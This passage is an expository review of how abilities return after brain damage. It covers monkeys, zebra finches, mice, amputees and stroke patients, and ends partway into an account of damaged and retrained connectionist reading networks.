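Their success rose unevenly. Monkey R became fairly successful with the substitute, then began to use the precision grip more often after about day 20 of training. Its success rate fell, recovered, and fell again when it switched more decisively after day 30, but by the end of training it was succeeding with the precision grip. Researchers call such a temporary drop a valley of recovery. Therapists see a similar drop when patients give up an easy substitute to practise the original movement.

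To explain the valley, Izawa and colleagues built a model that tracks a separate skill level for each grip. Let *P* be the monkey's skill with the precision grip. Practice changes it as follows:

after a trial with the precision grip: new *P* = *r* × *P* + *b*

after a trial with the substitute: new *P* = *r* × *P* + *t*

Here *r* is the share of the skill that the monkey retains from one trial to the next, *b* is the gain from practising the grip itself, and *t* is the gain that carries over from practising the other grip. Skill with the substitute follows the same rule, with its own values of *r* and *b*. The model also includes some spontaneous improvement after the lesion, which slows as the days pass. It then calculates each grip's chance of success from its skill level, the size of the well and the random error in the movement.

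The overall success rate depends on how often the monkey chooses each grip. If *q* is the share of attempts that use the precision grip, then

overall success = *q* × (success with the precision grip) + (1 − *q*) × (success with the substitute)

If a monkey succeeds 80 per cent of the time with the substitute and 50 per cent with the precision grip, switching completely to the precision grip makes it succeed less often, even though neither skill has got worse. If practice then raises the precision grip's success rate to 90 per cent, the monkey succeeds more often than it did with the substitute. By the model's estimate, the precision grip had less random error than the substitute, so it could become more accurate.

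In the fitted model, practising the substitute also helped the precision grip, probably because both use the index finger. For monkey R, a trial with the substitute helped the precision grip about half as much as a trial with the precision grip itself. In simulations, doubling this carry-over removed both drops, and setting it to zero deepened them. Hylin and colleagues reviewed animal experiments in which, by contrast, practice with the good limb could hinder later training of the bad one.

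Monkey N switched grips in the opposite direction. It used both grips from early on, and the model estimated that its precision grip had recovered further than its substitute grip. Around day 37, it went back to using mainly the substitute, and its success rate fell for a few days. According to the model, the success rate dropped in both monkeys because they switched to the less developed grip.

The evidence for the model is thin. It comes from two monkeys, with ten days of video for each, and the researchers chose those days partly to capture the switch between grips. The estimated gain from practising the precision grip was more than 200 times as large in monkey R as in monkey N, and the best-fitting form of spontaneous improvement also differed. The model shows how a valley could arise, but its estimates can't be used to predict how deep or long one would be in another animal.

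A workable substitute can delay a better solution. Early on, the substitute grip gets more food, so a monkey that chooses whichever grip gets more food will keep using the substitute. It then practices the precision grip less directly, and trying that grip means losing pellets the substitute would have secured. For monkey R, practice with the substitute made up for only about half of the missed practice. For monkey N, it helped the precision grip about as much as direct practice did, so the delay would have come from the monkey's choice of grip and not from slower learning.

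The model takes the monkeys' choices of grip from the videos as input and does not explain them. Izawa and colleagues suggest that macaques return to the precision grip because it is their usual way of handling small objects, and that growing success with it encourages them to persist. They compare the opposite outcome, staying with the substitute grip, to learned non-use, in which a stroke patient relies on the good arm and uses the affected one less than they could. In the original experiment, an untrained monkey used only the substitute grip when tested.

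## Songbirds whose song returns while part of the circuit stays silent

Monkey R regained its original grip, but videos of its hand could not show whether its brain was producing the grip in the original way. Researchers can compare behaviour and the brain activity behind it more closely in zebra finches. An adult male sings a single song that he learned when young. It consists of four to seven sounds, called syllables, in a fixed order that he repeats several times. Because he hardly varies the song, recordings can reveal even a small change. Researchers have also mapped the groups of neurons that produce it. One of these groups, HVC, seems to generate the song's timing and sends signals to a motor area called RA.

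### Muting inhibitory neurons

HVC contains excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), Torok, Luebbert and colleagues permanently muted a fraction of the inhibitory neurons in adult males. They injected a virus carrying the gene for part of the tetanus toxin and a genetic switch that is active in inhibitory neurons. The toxin stops a neuron from releasing its chemical signals, so the neuron can still fire but no longer affects its neighbours when it does.

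The birds sang as before for a day or two. The song then began to break down, and some syllables lasted far longer than any a healthy adult produces. By day 10 it did not resemble the original at all. Over the following weeks the birds produced only very short sounds with irregular gaps, and no two renditions were alike. The old structure began to return around days 40 to 50, and by about day 70 the song was very close to the one before the injection.

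Control birds received a virus that had the same backbone but made only a fluorescent protein. Their song never changed, so neither the surgery nor the infection can explain the breakdown.

Recovery does not seem to depend on the circuit that young finches use to learn their song. Young finches learn by trial and error over two to three months, about as long as the adults took to recover, so the adults might have relearned their song by practising. Learning at that young age requires an area called LMAN, which adds variation to the song. Torok and colleagues destroyed most of LMAN in three adults before muting the inhibitory neurons, and the song still broke down and returned on much the same schedule.

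A related experiment, reported in *Unsupervised restoration of a complex learned behavior after large scale neuronal perturbation*, tested the role of practice more directly. Researchers disrupted most of the excitatory neurons in the same area. The song recovered fully within two weeks, and it improved substantially even in birds they kept from singing. In Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again*, Carlos Lois, who led the work, compares this to a pianist with brain damage who wakes up one day able to play again.

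Referees of a later version of the inhibitory-neuron study, *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, found gaps in the evidence. They wanted direct proof that the virus had muted inhibitory neurons and not other cells. They also asked for an analysis of syllable order, because the existing measurements might not distinguish the original sequence from a rearranged one. For the birds without LMAN, the paper showed example recordings but did not measure how closely the recovered song matched the original. These gaps weaken the explanation of the recovery more than they weaken the finding that the song came back.

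### The same song from a different circuit state

The neurons did not return to normal along with the song. In the first few days after the injection, HVC was overactive, and the team recorded seven seizure-like events in three birds. By day 20 its neurons were firing less than those of control birds, and their rate was still well below normal at day 70. RA changed in the opposite direction, from too little firing to too much.

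Some features of the activity recovered. Five days after the injection, large nighttime voltage swings in HVC were nearly four times their normal size. They also became more frequent while the song was degraded, but their rate returned to normal around day 50. Neurons in HVC normally fire at particular points in a slow electrical rhythm. They lost this timing when the song broke down and regained it as the song returned, although the rhythm remained unusually strong.

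Simple arithmetic shows how different states can give the same output. Suppose a circuit's output is its excitation minus its inhibition, and that these start at 10 and 4:

10 − 4 = 6

If half the inhibition disappears, the output rises to 8. If excitation then falls to 8, the output is back to normal:

8 − 2 = 6

Someone who measured only the output would conclude that the circuit had been repaired, even though both of its components have changed. This example shows only why a normal result does not require normal parts, since a real circuit has to restore a precise sequence as well as a total.

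These finches truly recovered by the definition used for the stroke patients and macaques, because they sang the original syllables again rather than a simpler song. The compensation took place inside the circuit. Torok and colleagues conclude that HVC had reorganised into a new state that could produce the original song.

That conclusion rests on recordings made at night, when the birds were not singing. The team chose these periods because the degraded songs varied too much to line up neural activity across renditions. Firing may have been closer to normal during the recovered song than at night. The team also did not injure the birds a second time, so it is unknown whether the new state is more fragile than the old one.

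The biological process behind the change is also uncertain. At day 25, the treated birds had about three times the usual number of microglia in HVC. These immune cells help reshape connections between neurons and are also plentiful in young finches learning to sing. Their number was back to normal by day 90. They may have helped rebuild the circuit, but they may equally have contributed to the breakdown.

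### Sudden and permanent loss

An ability can return after an injury without any other part taking over if the lost part was never needed for it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found an example in Nif, a group of neurons that sends excitatory signals to HVC. They destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five finches. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

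In five other finches, the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons for a few hours. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but they sounded like young finches just starting to learn, or like adults that have lost HVC. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because the same dose injected closer to HVC had no effect. Even a third of that dose disrupted the song when injected into Nif.

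Switching Nif off briefly therefore appeared to do more harm than destroying it. But the birds with lesions had not sung for two days after surgery, and a temporary deficit could have resolved in that time. To test this, the team implanted electrodes in 11 birds and used an electric current to destroy Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In four of the birds, the current destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif.

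In these four birds, HVC activity dropped immediately and then recovered over several hours. The birds started singing again after a little over an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal. By the third day, the pattern of HVC activity during singing differed from the original no more than it would from the normal drift in such recordings. Across all 11 birds, HVC changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif, which suggests that the loss of Nif caused the disruption.

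The team simulated HVC as a chain of 80 groups of neurons in which each group triggers the next. A neuron in the chain fires when

input from the previous group + input from Nif ≥ threshold

Suppose a neuron has a firing threshold of 10 units and receives 8 from the previous group and 3 from Nif. The total of 11 makes it fire. Without Nif it receives only 8, so it stays silent and the chain may stop there. But neurons tend to adjust themselves until they fire at their usual rate, a process called homeostatic regulation. If the threshold drops to 7, an input of 8 is enough again and the song can run to its end.

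The connections along the chain store the order of the song throughout. In the simulation, Nif only helps to keep the neurons close enough to their threshold. The simulated song also slowed and often ended early after the loss, as did the real birds' songs. Otchy and colleagues could not rule out other mechanisms, but their recordings show that HVC regained its own activity.

They call Nif's role in adult song permissive, meaning the song depends on Nif's activity in the short term but not on any information Nif provides. An instructive part supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. HVC was already generating the sequence before the lesion, and afterwards only had to readjust to the missing input.

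The researchers saw the same contrast in rats trained on the timed lever task, a skill that survives permanent loss of the motor cortex. Muscimol in the motor cortex severely disrupted the performance of five rats. One of the five later had its motor cortex destroyed, and ten days afterward it performed the task as well as it had before the surgery.

The muted neurons in Torok's finches are harder to classify. The song took about two months to return, rather than the two days it took after the loss of Nif, and HVC settled at an abnormal firing rate. This suggests a larger reorganisation, but some of it could still have been homeostatic. The virus also left many inhibitory neurons working. The experiment cannot show whether the muted neurons had supplied information that other neurons later provided, or had mainly kept the circuit's activity within a workable range.

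### Losing two parts of the eye-movement system

One way to identify a substitute is to remove it as well. Researchers do this with language models when they remove several components together. A classic example in animals involves saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make from one point to another. Electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, triggers saccades, and each structure has its own connections to the brainstem circuits that drive eye movements.

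In *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements*, Schiller, True and Conway (1979) found that monkeys had only subtle deficits after losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but lost control of their saccades after losing both. According to the review *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex*, monkeys without the frontal eye field at first neglected the opposite side of their visual field and looked towards it less often, but this passed. Monkeys that had lost both areas recovered little.

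MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes a test in which monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board. Monkeys with both lesions could no longer direct their eyes to the pieces, but they still removed and ate them.

Two subtle deficits would add up to only a moderate one, so the near-total loss after both lesions suggests that either pathway can support saccades but nothing else in the brain can replace both. The pathways are degenerate, not exact copies. *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* reports that monkeys without a superior colliculus can still shift their gaze accurately, but they start later and move more slowly.

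The double lesion does not show that each pathway could work alone from the start. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques (Bell and Bultitude, 2018), describes an experiment in which researchers temporarily inactivated the superior colliculus and then stimulated the frontal eye field. About half the time the eyes did not jump, and when they did, their landing points varied abnormally. Inactivating large parts of the colliculus on both sides with muscimol also abolished saccades to visual targets, although monkeys that lose the colliculus permanently can make these saccades again after some time.

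In Bell and Bultitude's interpretation, the surviving pathway can compensate, but only after it has had time to reorganise. The finches suggest that the brainstem circuits may instead depend on a steady input from the colliculus and need time to readjust when it stops. In that case the frontal eye field would not have to learn anything new. Recordings from the brainstem during recovery, like those from HVC, could help distinguish these explanations.

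A double lesion can also implicate the wrong parts. In an experiment by Mortimer Mishkin, monkeys had mild trouble recognising objects after losing either the amygdala or the hippocampus, two structures deep in the temporal lobe, and serious trouble after losing both. Each structure seemed able to compensate for the loss of the other. But the surgeon had to damage nearby cortex to reach them. Later experiments found that damaging only this cortex caused a similar memory deficit, while destroying the amygdala and hippocampus but sparing the cortex caused none.

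### What each pattern of loss can prove

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden loss causes a deficit | The ability depends on the part's activity at that moment | Whether the part supplies information or only keeps another area working |
| The ability returns after a permanent loss | What remains can produce the ability | Whether another part took over, a disturbed area readjusted or the animal changed its strategy |
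| A single permanent loss causes no deficit | The part is dispensable under the conditions tested | Whether another part covers for it, and whether it matters in other conditions |
| Either loss causes a passing deficit, but both together cause a lasting one | The ability can return only if at least one of the two survives | Whether the survivor changed its role, and whether the surgery damaged something else |

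A larger loss does not always cause a larger deficit. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) reports that disabling the whole dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, often leaves an animal able to recall an existing memory. Yet silencing 6 to 9 per cent of its neurons impairs recall if those neurons were active when the memory formed, whereas silencing a similar number of random neurons does not. Removing the whole structure could therefore fail to reveal what some of its cells do when the rest are working.

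Permanent lesions can also make a part look more important than it is, because damage spreads. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) reports that destroying the primary visual cortex in seven mice also killed many neurons in the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals. The mice regained much, but not all, of their ability to detect faint patterns. The remaining deficit could have come from the loss of either the cortex or the thalamic neurons.

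The team then used light to reversibly silence the visual cortex in 13 mice. At first they silenced it on a third of the trials, and the mice became much worse at detecting the patterns. Next they kept it silent throughout every session for six days. By the first full day, the mice were detecting patterns about as well as they had without the light. Finally, the team went back to silencing it on a third of the trials.

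The brief silencing brought the deficit back within the first session. If the visual cortex were only permissive, a downstream area should have adjusted to its absence by then, and the silencing should have done little harm. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on the visual cortex for this task and can use another area when it is unavailable, but return to the visual cortex once it works again.

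The mice performed about as well at the start of each silenced session as at the end of the previous one. This suggests that the downstream area did not readjust during each session and then revert overnight, when the visual cortex was active, since the mice would then have started each session poorly. The light reduced firing in the visual cortex by about 76 per cent, so the remaining activity may have helped them, but it cannot account for the whole recovery because the mice with surgical lesions also improved.

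## Whether surviving brain tissue takes on new functions

The mice that learned to detect patterns with their visual cortex silenced must have relied at least partly on other tissue. That tissue may always have been able to detect patterns, or it may have gained the ability. Researchers cannot tell which from an animal's behaviour, since the finches regained their original song while their circuit's firing stayed abnormal.

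Many neuroscientists believe that spared areas of cortex can take over the functions of damaged ones, a process they call reorganisation. The idea has influenced stroke treatment. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* (Taub, Mark and Uswatte, 2014) describes constraint-induced therapy, in which patients train the weak arm intensively and therapists discourage them from compensating with the good one. In one trial, 21 people with long-standing strokes were using the weak arm 14 per cent as much as before the stroke. After two weeks this rose to 52 per cent, while 20 patients on a placebo treatment changed little. Taub and colleagues credit the therapy's success partly to overcoming learned non-use and partly to reorganisation of the cortex. The trial shows that the training works, but not which explanation is right.

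### Maps that shift after a loss

Much of the evidence for reorganisation comes from maps of touch. The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain's outer layer that receives signals from the skin, contains a map of the body in which neighbouring fingers lie side by side and the face lies next to the hand. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) review the classic experiments on this map and argue that other researchers have misread them.

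In one of these experiments, researchers amputated an adult monkey's middle finger. The part of the map that had responded to this finger later responded to the index and ring fingers. In monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm, touching the chin activated the hand area. This was more surprising, because very few nerve fibres cross the border between the hand and face areas.

The motor cortex also seemed to change. Researchers caused small strokes in the hand area of squirrel monkeys' motor cortex, then trained them on a task requiring dexterity. The monkeys regained their skill in three to four weeks. Nearby sites that had moved the elbow and shoulder when electrically stimulated now moved the fingers and wrist.

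In newborn ferrets, researchers diverted nerve fibres from the eye into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex contained patches of neurons that each responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as is typical of visual cortex. The animals could also use this route to tell a light from a sound. They kept this ability when the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, but largely lost it when the researchers destroyed the auditory cortex there.

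### Three conditions for reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer argue that a changed map is not enough to show that an area has a new function. They set three conditions:

1. The area responds to an input it did not have before or, in motor cortex, produces a new output.
2. It performs a computation that the same area does not perform in an ordinary brain.
3. The rest of the brain uses the result to guide behaviour.

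They conclude that none of the classic studies convincingly meets all three. The ferret study comes closest. The ferrets' auditory cortex had a new input, an unusual arrangement of neurons and a demonstrable role in behaviour. But the ferrets only had to notice a light and distinguish it from a sound, so the task did not test whether they used the neurons' preference for angles. The original researchers suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever signals reach them, so the auditory cortex may not have acquired a new computation. The experiment also depended on surgery that has no counterpart in natural recovery.

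A study of strokes in mice tested more directly whether neurons take on new functions. Each of a mouse's whiskers has its own small cluster of neurons, called a barrel, in the somatosensory cortex. Some neurons in a barrel also respond to neighbouring whiskers. The researchers destroyed the barrel for one whisker and followed neurons in the barrels around it. If these neurons were taking over the lost barrel's function, more of them should have begun responding to the whisker that had lost its barrel.

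After the stroke, no additional neurons began responding to that whisker. At first, fewer of the surrounding neurons responded to it, and their responses were weaker. The number that responded later returned to its original level by itself, but the responses remained weak. They grew stronger only when the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on the remaining one and so strengthened connections that existed before the stroke.

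### How a map can show a false takeover

Researchers often draw body maps by a winner-takes-all rule. They label each site with whichever body part produces the largest response there and ignore the rest. Suppose one site responds to touch on three fingers as follows:

index finger 10, middle finger 6, thumb 4

The map assigns this site to the index finger. If the index finger is then lost, the researchers can test only the other two, so the map assigns the site to the middle finger. The middle finger appears to have taken over the site, although its response there is still 6.

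Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment showing that this can happen with real data. Researchers numbed people's index fingers with a nerve block and mapped the hand area of their brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The thumb and middle finger seemed to have taken over the index finger's area. But the researchers got a statistically identical map when they used scans taken before the injection and left out the index finger's data, even though every finger had been working normally at the time. A nerve block is brief, so the experiment cannot rule out changes that develop over months.

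Most of the change in the monkeys' maps was visible immediately after a nerve injury, before new connections could have grown, which suggests that the loss had exposed weak inputs already present. The maps then continued to change for months. Makin and Krakauer accept that this later refinement may be real and consider it ordinary plasticity. They also point out that people who lose a finger do not gain a finer sense of touch in the fingers beside it, as they might if the extra brain area were useful.

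In the monkeys whose hand area responded to the chin, the change was below the cortex. The response disappeared when researchers inactivated the hand's relay in the brainstem, but not when they inactivated the face area of the cortex. Signals from the face were therefore reaching the hand area through the hand's usual pathway.

The motor maps were also a poor guide to recovery. Other squirrel monkeys recovered without training in about two months, even though the finger area next to the stroke shrank. In a separate experiment, two monkeys lost the entire hand area of the motor cortex and recovered considerably within about four months. Inactivating the rest of the motor cortex at nine months did not bring the deficit back, but inactivating the premotor areas did. These areas lie in front of the motor cortex and already had hand representations before the injury.

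### Strengthening what was already there

The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023) summarises Makin and Krakauer's alternative view that the brain adapts by using latent capacities it has had since birth. An injury can remove inhibition that was hiding a weak input, and practice can strengthen that input. The area then contributes more to behaviour while performing much the same operation as before.

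Experiments on deaf cats show why this explanation is appealing and why it is hard to test. In three cats deafened soon after birth, researchers cooled a region that hearing cats use to locate sounds. The cooling almost abolished the deaf cats' ability to turn towards visual targets on the opposite side, but did not affect how hearing cats responded to the same targets. The region had therefore become necessary for a visual task. However, some of its neurons also respond to vision in hearing cats, and its job in both groups was to work out where something is. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the region kept its computation and received a stronger visual input. Someone who defines a region's function by the behaviour that depends on it could reasonably say that the function had changed.

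De Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, raise another problem for the idea that surviving brain areas take over lost functions. An area that takes on a new function should perform its old one worse, yet they know of hardly any patients who lost one ability as they regained another. They find it unsatisfying to explain this by spare capacity in the area, because brain tissue uses so much energy that keeping some of it idle would be wasteful.

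But de Wit and Matheson also doubt that each area has one fixed computation. They cite an experiment in which sighted people wore blindfolds and practised Braille intensively for five days. Using magnetic stimulation, the researchers showed that by the end the participants' visual cortex was contributing to their sense of touch. If an area's role changes this easily with the task, it is hard to say which of its computations are new.

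The latent-capacity explanation can also become circular, because whenever an area supports an ability, one can say that it must already have had the capacity. Researchers can test the claim only if they measure the area before the loss. They did this in the mouse study, and they can do it in people when an amputation is planned.

### People scanned before and after an amputation

For *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues spent seven years recruiting people who were about to lose an arm. Of the 18 candidates they identified, three completed the full procedure. Each had two scans before the operation and further scans three and six months after it. One returned for another scan after a year and a half, and another after five years. For comparison, 16 people without amputations had scans over a similar six-month period.

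In the scanner, the participants tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the operation, they tried to move the fingers of the missing hand. All three still felt that hand vividly, and the muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted when they tried to move it. Trying to move the hand activated the sensorimotor cortex in a way that imagining the movement did not.

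To detect shifts in the map, the team divided the relevant strip of cortex into 49 numbered segments and calculated the centre of the activity for each body part:

centre = sum of (segment number × activity) ÷ sum of activity

If lip movements activate segments 10 and 12 equally, the centre of lip activity is 11. If they later also activate segment 14 just as strongly, the centre moves to 12. In all three participants, the centres for the hand, fingers and lips moved no more over six months than in the comparison group, and lip activity did not spread into the hand area.

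The team also trained a computer program on the scans taken before surgery to recognise which finger a participant was moving. After surgery, the program identified movements of the missing fingers better than chance. It was right about 90 per cent of the time for one person after a year and a half, and 67 per cent for another after five years. The second person already had poor control of the hand before the operation. Some measures suggested that activity for individual fingers had become slightly less distinct.

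This is strong evidence against a large takeover in these three adults. Schone and colleagues also found no sign that other inputs had grown stronger in the hand area, although Makin and Krakauer's explanation would allow such strengthening. Makin is an author of both papers. In the later one, Schone and colleagues conclude that losing input changes the adult map even less than opponents of reorganisation had thought.

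In an earlier study, *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015) scanned 17 people who had already lost an arm or hand. The centre of the lip area was on average 7.8 millimetres closer to the hand area on the affected side than on the other, though it did not reach the hand area. The size of the difference was unrelated to phantom pain and ranged from about 20 millimetres in the opposite direction to 33 millimetres towards the hand. Without scans from before the amputations, the researchers could not tell whether the lip area had moved. But with so much variation, three people are too few to rule out a small average shift.

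Age may also matter. Schone and colleagues note that other researchers have observed remapping in children with amputations. They also note that some researchers think a preserved map and a reorganised one can coexist.

### Where maps do change

Other recent work still favours reorganisation. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance* describes two people with phantom limb pain who were treated with magnetic stimulation. Before treatment, both had an enlarged motor map for the remaining part of the limb. Afterwards, the difference between the two sides of the brain shrank and the pain decreased. The researchers think this best fits the classic account, in which reorganisation causes the pain, but acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish this account from one in which the hand area persists.

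After damage to the facial nerve, some patients develop synkinesis, in which one facial movement sets off another. *Beyond motor recovery*, a review of facial paralysis, reports that changes in the motor cortex are greater in people with worse synkinesis, and infers that the changes are not a mere by-product. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because the nerve damage could cause both the brain changes and the symptoms.

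*Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps* (Weber, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 people whose hand nerves had been cut and surgically repaired. The researchers vibrated each fingertip during a brain scan and measured how much the resulting patterns of activity differed. On average, the patterns were as distinct from one another as those of 30 healthy people, but the relationships between the fingers' patterns had changed, especially for the middle finger.

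Regrowing nerve fibres have no guide to their original destinations. If fibres that once served the middle finger grow into the ring finger, touching the ring finger will activate the area of cortex that used to respond to the middle finger. The cortex's map of the hand changes even though the cortex processes its incoming signals as before. Weber and colleagues think this probably explains most of what they saw.

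Two of their findings are harder to explain by misdirected nerves. The cortex responded more strongly than usual to the repaired hand, probably because inhibition had decreased. The map of the uninjured hand was also unusual, perhaps because patients had begun using that hand differently. These are signs of plasticity in the cortex, but the team found no reliable link between abnormal maps and patients' ability to locate touch or use the hand.

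### Language after a stroke

An amputation deprives healthy cortex of input, whereas a stroke destroys the tissue itself. Language is a good test of what spared tissue can do after a stroke, because in most people it depends mainly on the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere has areas with a similar structure. More than a third of stroke survivors develop aphasia, an impairment of language, and it persists in at least 40 per cent of them.

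Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic functional reorganization in post-stroke aphasia*, review fMRI studies of recovery. They describe a model in which the outcome depends on how much of the left hemisphere's language network survives:

| Damage to the left language network | What supports language afterwards | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Core regions intact | Mainly the original network | Almost complete |
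| Core regions damaged | Tissue around the injury, then secondary language areas on the left | Incomplete |
| Severe damage to the network | Matching areas in the right hemisphere | Most limited |

The best results therefore come from tissue that already functioned most like the original. Xu and colleagues use "reorganisation" to mean changes in activity and in the connections between areas. Makin and Krakauer would call most of these changes plasticity.

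Researchers disagree about whether the right hemisphere helps language recover after a stroke in the left. According to one theory, the left hemisphere normally inhibits the right. A stroke weakens this inhibition, and the overactive right hemisphere then suppresses what remains of the language network on the left. In support of this, some trials improved patients' language by using magnetic stimulation to reduce activity on the right. Activity in one right frontal area has also accompanied mistakes in naming objects. But other studies found that patients with extensive damage on the left improved as activity on the right increased.

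Patients who depend on the right hemisphere have poor outcomes, but they have also lost the most tissue and might do even worse without that hemisphere's help. Their outcomes therefore do not show that it is hindering them. More activity can reflect greater effort as well as greater ability. Many of the studies are small and differ in their patients and language tasks, so some of the disagreement may come from their methods.

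Some of the help comes from areas that are not specific to language. In the first two weeks after a stroke, activity in a frontal region involved in sustained attention predicts later language recovery. Such an area could help a patient search for a word by providing the same attention and control as in other difficult tasks.

### Language after damage around birth

If cortex can take on an entirely new function, it should do so most easily early in life. Yet Makin and Krakauer report that most children who have a stroke between the middle of pregnancy and the first month after birth develop lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception, because some children with left-hemisphere damage develop normal language, with activity in the right-hemisphere areas that mirror the usual language areas.

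Makin and Krakauer also describe a person born without a left temporal lobe, whose language activity was entirely in the right hemisphere. The same areas are active, though less strongly, when people with intact brains process language. Early damage to the right hemisphere can also impair language, which suggests that this hemisphere normally contributes to language development and is not merely active alongside the left.

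These cases support the idea that a substitute depends on a capacity the brain already had, but they also show that having the capacity is not enough. Adults have language-related areas in the right hemisphere too, but recover much less when a stroke destroys the network on the left. The two hemispheres may have become too different by adulthood, or the young brain may be better at strengthening weak connections. Makin and Krakauer leave this question open.

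If they are right, the brain's structure limits which substitutes are possible, while age and training affect how well one develops. A person's abilities before the injury are then an incomplete guide to which substitutes could develop, because a useful capacity may have been too weak to affect behaviour. If areas can acquire wholly new functions, a substitute could also appear where there was no trace of it before. Unlike strokes, operations that remove brain tissue are planned, so researchers could look for such traces beforehand and check whether the areas that later support the ability are the ones that had them.

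## Small neural networks that are damaged and retrained

Researchers can check exactly what the surviving parts of an artificial network did before the damage, because they can record the strength of every connection. Psychologists and computer scientists began damaging and retraining small networks in the 1980s, mainly to explain why people with brain injuries misread words.

### Reading errors after damage

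In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported an experiment on a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off partly at random. After training it, they added noise to its weights and retrained it on some of the items it had learned. Its performance also improved on the items left out of the retraining.

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a different kind of network to turn the spelling of 40 short words into their meanings. Its 28 input units represented letters and sent signals through 40 intermediate units to 68 output units, each of which stood for one feature of meaning. This first pass gave only a rough pattern. A group of "clean-up" units received the pattern and sent signals back, adjusting it repeatedly until it settled on the exact meaning of a word. Such a stable pattern is called an attractor because the network moves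 towards it from any pattern nearby.

The researchers removed some units or connections, or added noise to the weights. The damaged network sometimes settled on the meaning of the wrong word. Given "cat", it might produce the meaning of "dog", a semantic error, or of "cot", a visual error. Visual errors were more common after damage near the input and semantic errors after damage near the output, but damage at almost every site produced both. After severe damage, the network could sometimes still tell a word's category when it could no longer identify the word.

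People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain injury, make the same mixture of errors. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) gives the example of a patient reading "river" as "ocean". Neuropsychologists had little idea why such varied symptoms occur together in nearly every patient. The network showed that a single injury could cause them all. Words with similar spellings begin with similar rough patterns, which the clean-up units normally separate, so damage to those units can cause visual errors as well as semantic ones. However, later simulations produced the same mixture in a network with no clean-up units, so the errors alone cannot show that a patient's brain works like either network.

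### Retraining on half the words

Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested how well a version of the reading network could relearn after damage. Before the damage, the network read all 40 words correctly. Plaut removed enough connections at one site to reduce its accuracy to about 20 per cent, then retrained it on half the words, going through them 50 times. The two halves contained equal numbers of words that the damaged network could still read. Plaut repeated the procedure for 20 random lesions at each site, and also with the two halves swapped.

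How well the network recovered depended heavily on where it was damaged. After losing half the connections from the clean-up units, it needed fewer than 20 retraining passes to read more than 90 per cent of the treated words, and its score on the untreated words rose from 20 to 68 per cent. After losing 30 per cent of the connections from the letter units, it needed more than 40 passes to read as many of the treated words, and its score on the untreated words did not improve.

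Plaut attributes this to the connections' different functions. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a weight change that helps with "dog" tends to help with "cat" too. The connections from the letter units convert spelling into something closer to meaning. Since words with similar spellings usually have unrelated meanings, a change that helps with "cat" doesn't consistently help with "cot". After damage to the connections between the intermediate and output units, untreated words improved 24 per cent as much as treated ones, compared with 61 per cent after damage to the clean-up connections.

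A similar benefit appeared in a patient known as EE, a postal worker who had trouble connecting written words to their meanings after a fall injured his brain. The psychologists Max Coltheart and Sally Byng had him practise 12 words that end in "-ough", using cards that showed each word with a picture of its meaning drawn on it. He read four of the words correctly before the therapy and all 12 afterwards. His score on 12 similar words he had not practised rose from one to seven. In a second study with common words, his score rose from 44 to 100 per cent on the treated words and from 44 to 85 per cent on the untreated ones. His reading had been stable before the therapy, so spontaneous recovery does not explain the gains.

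Other patients improve only on the words they practise. The simulations suggest that these patients have damage nearer the processing of spelling, and that patients like EE have damage nearer the processing of meaning. To test this, researchers would need to locate each patient's impairment by some other method before therapy began.

Plaut also asked which words a therapist should choose. A second network learned 100 invented words whose meanings were small (typical) or large (atypical) variations on one prototype. After damage, retraining on atypical words helped untreated words more than retraining on typical ones did, mainly because retraining on typical words made the network worse at untreated atypical words. A varied set of atypical words averages out to something near the prototype, while typical words give little information about the exceptions. Plaut's longer article of the same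 title (1996) develops these simulations towards a theory of rehabilitation. Clinical trials would need to test whether the advice holds for patients, since real categories are far more complicated than variations on one prototype.

### Why unpractised items come back

These networks use distributed storage, in which each word depends on many weights and each weight affects many words. An example with two weights shows how this lets one item benefit from practice on another. Suppose the weights are 3 and 2. The correct output for item A is their sum, 5, and the correct output for item B is the first weight alone, 3. Damage then adds 2 to one of the weights, with an equal chance of hitting either, and the network retrains on item A alone.

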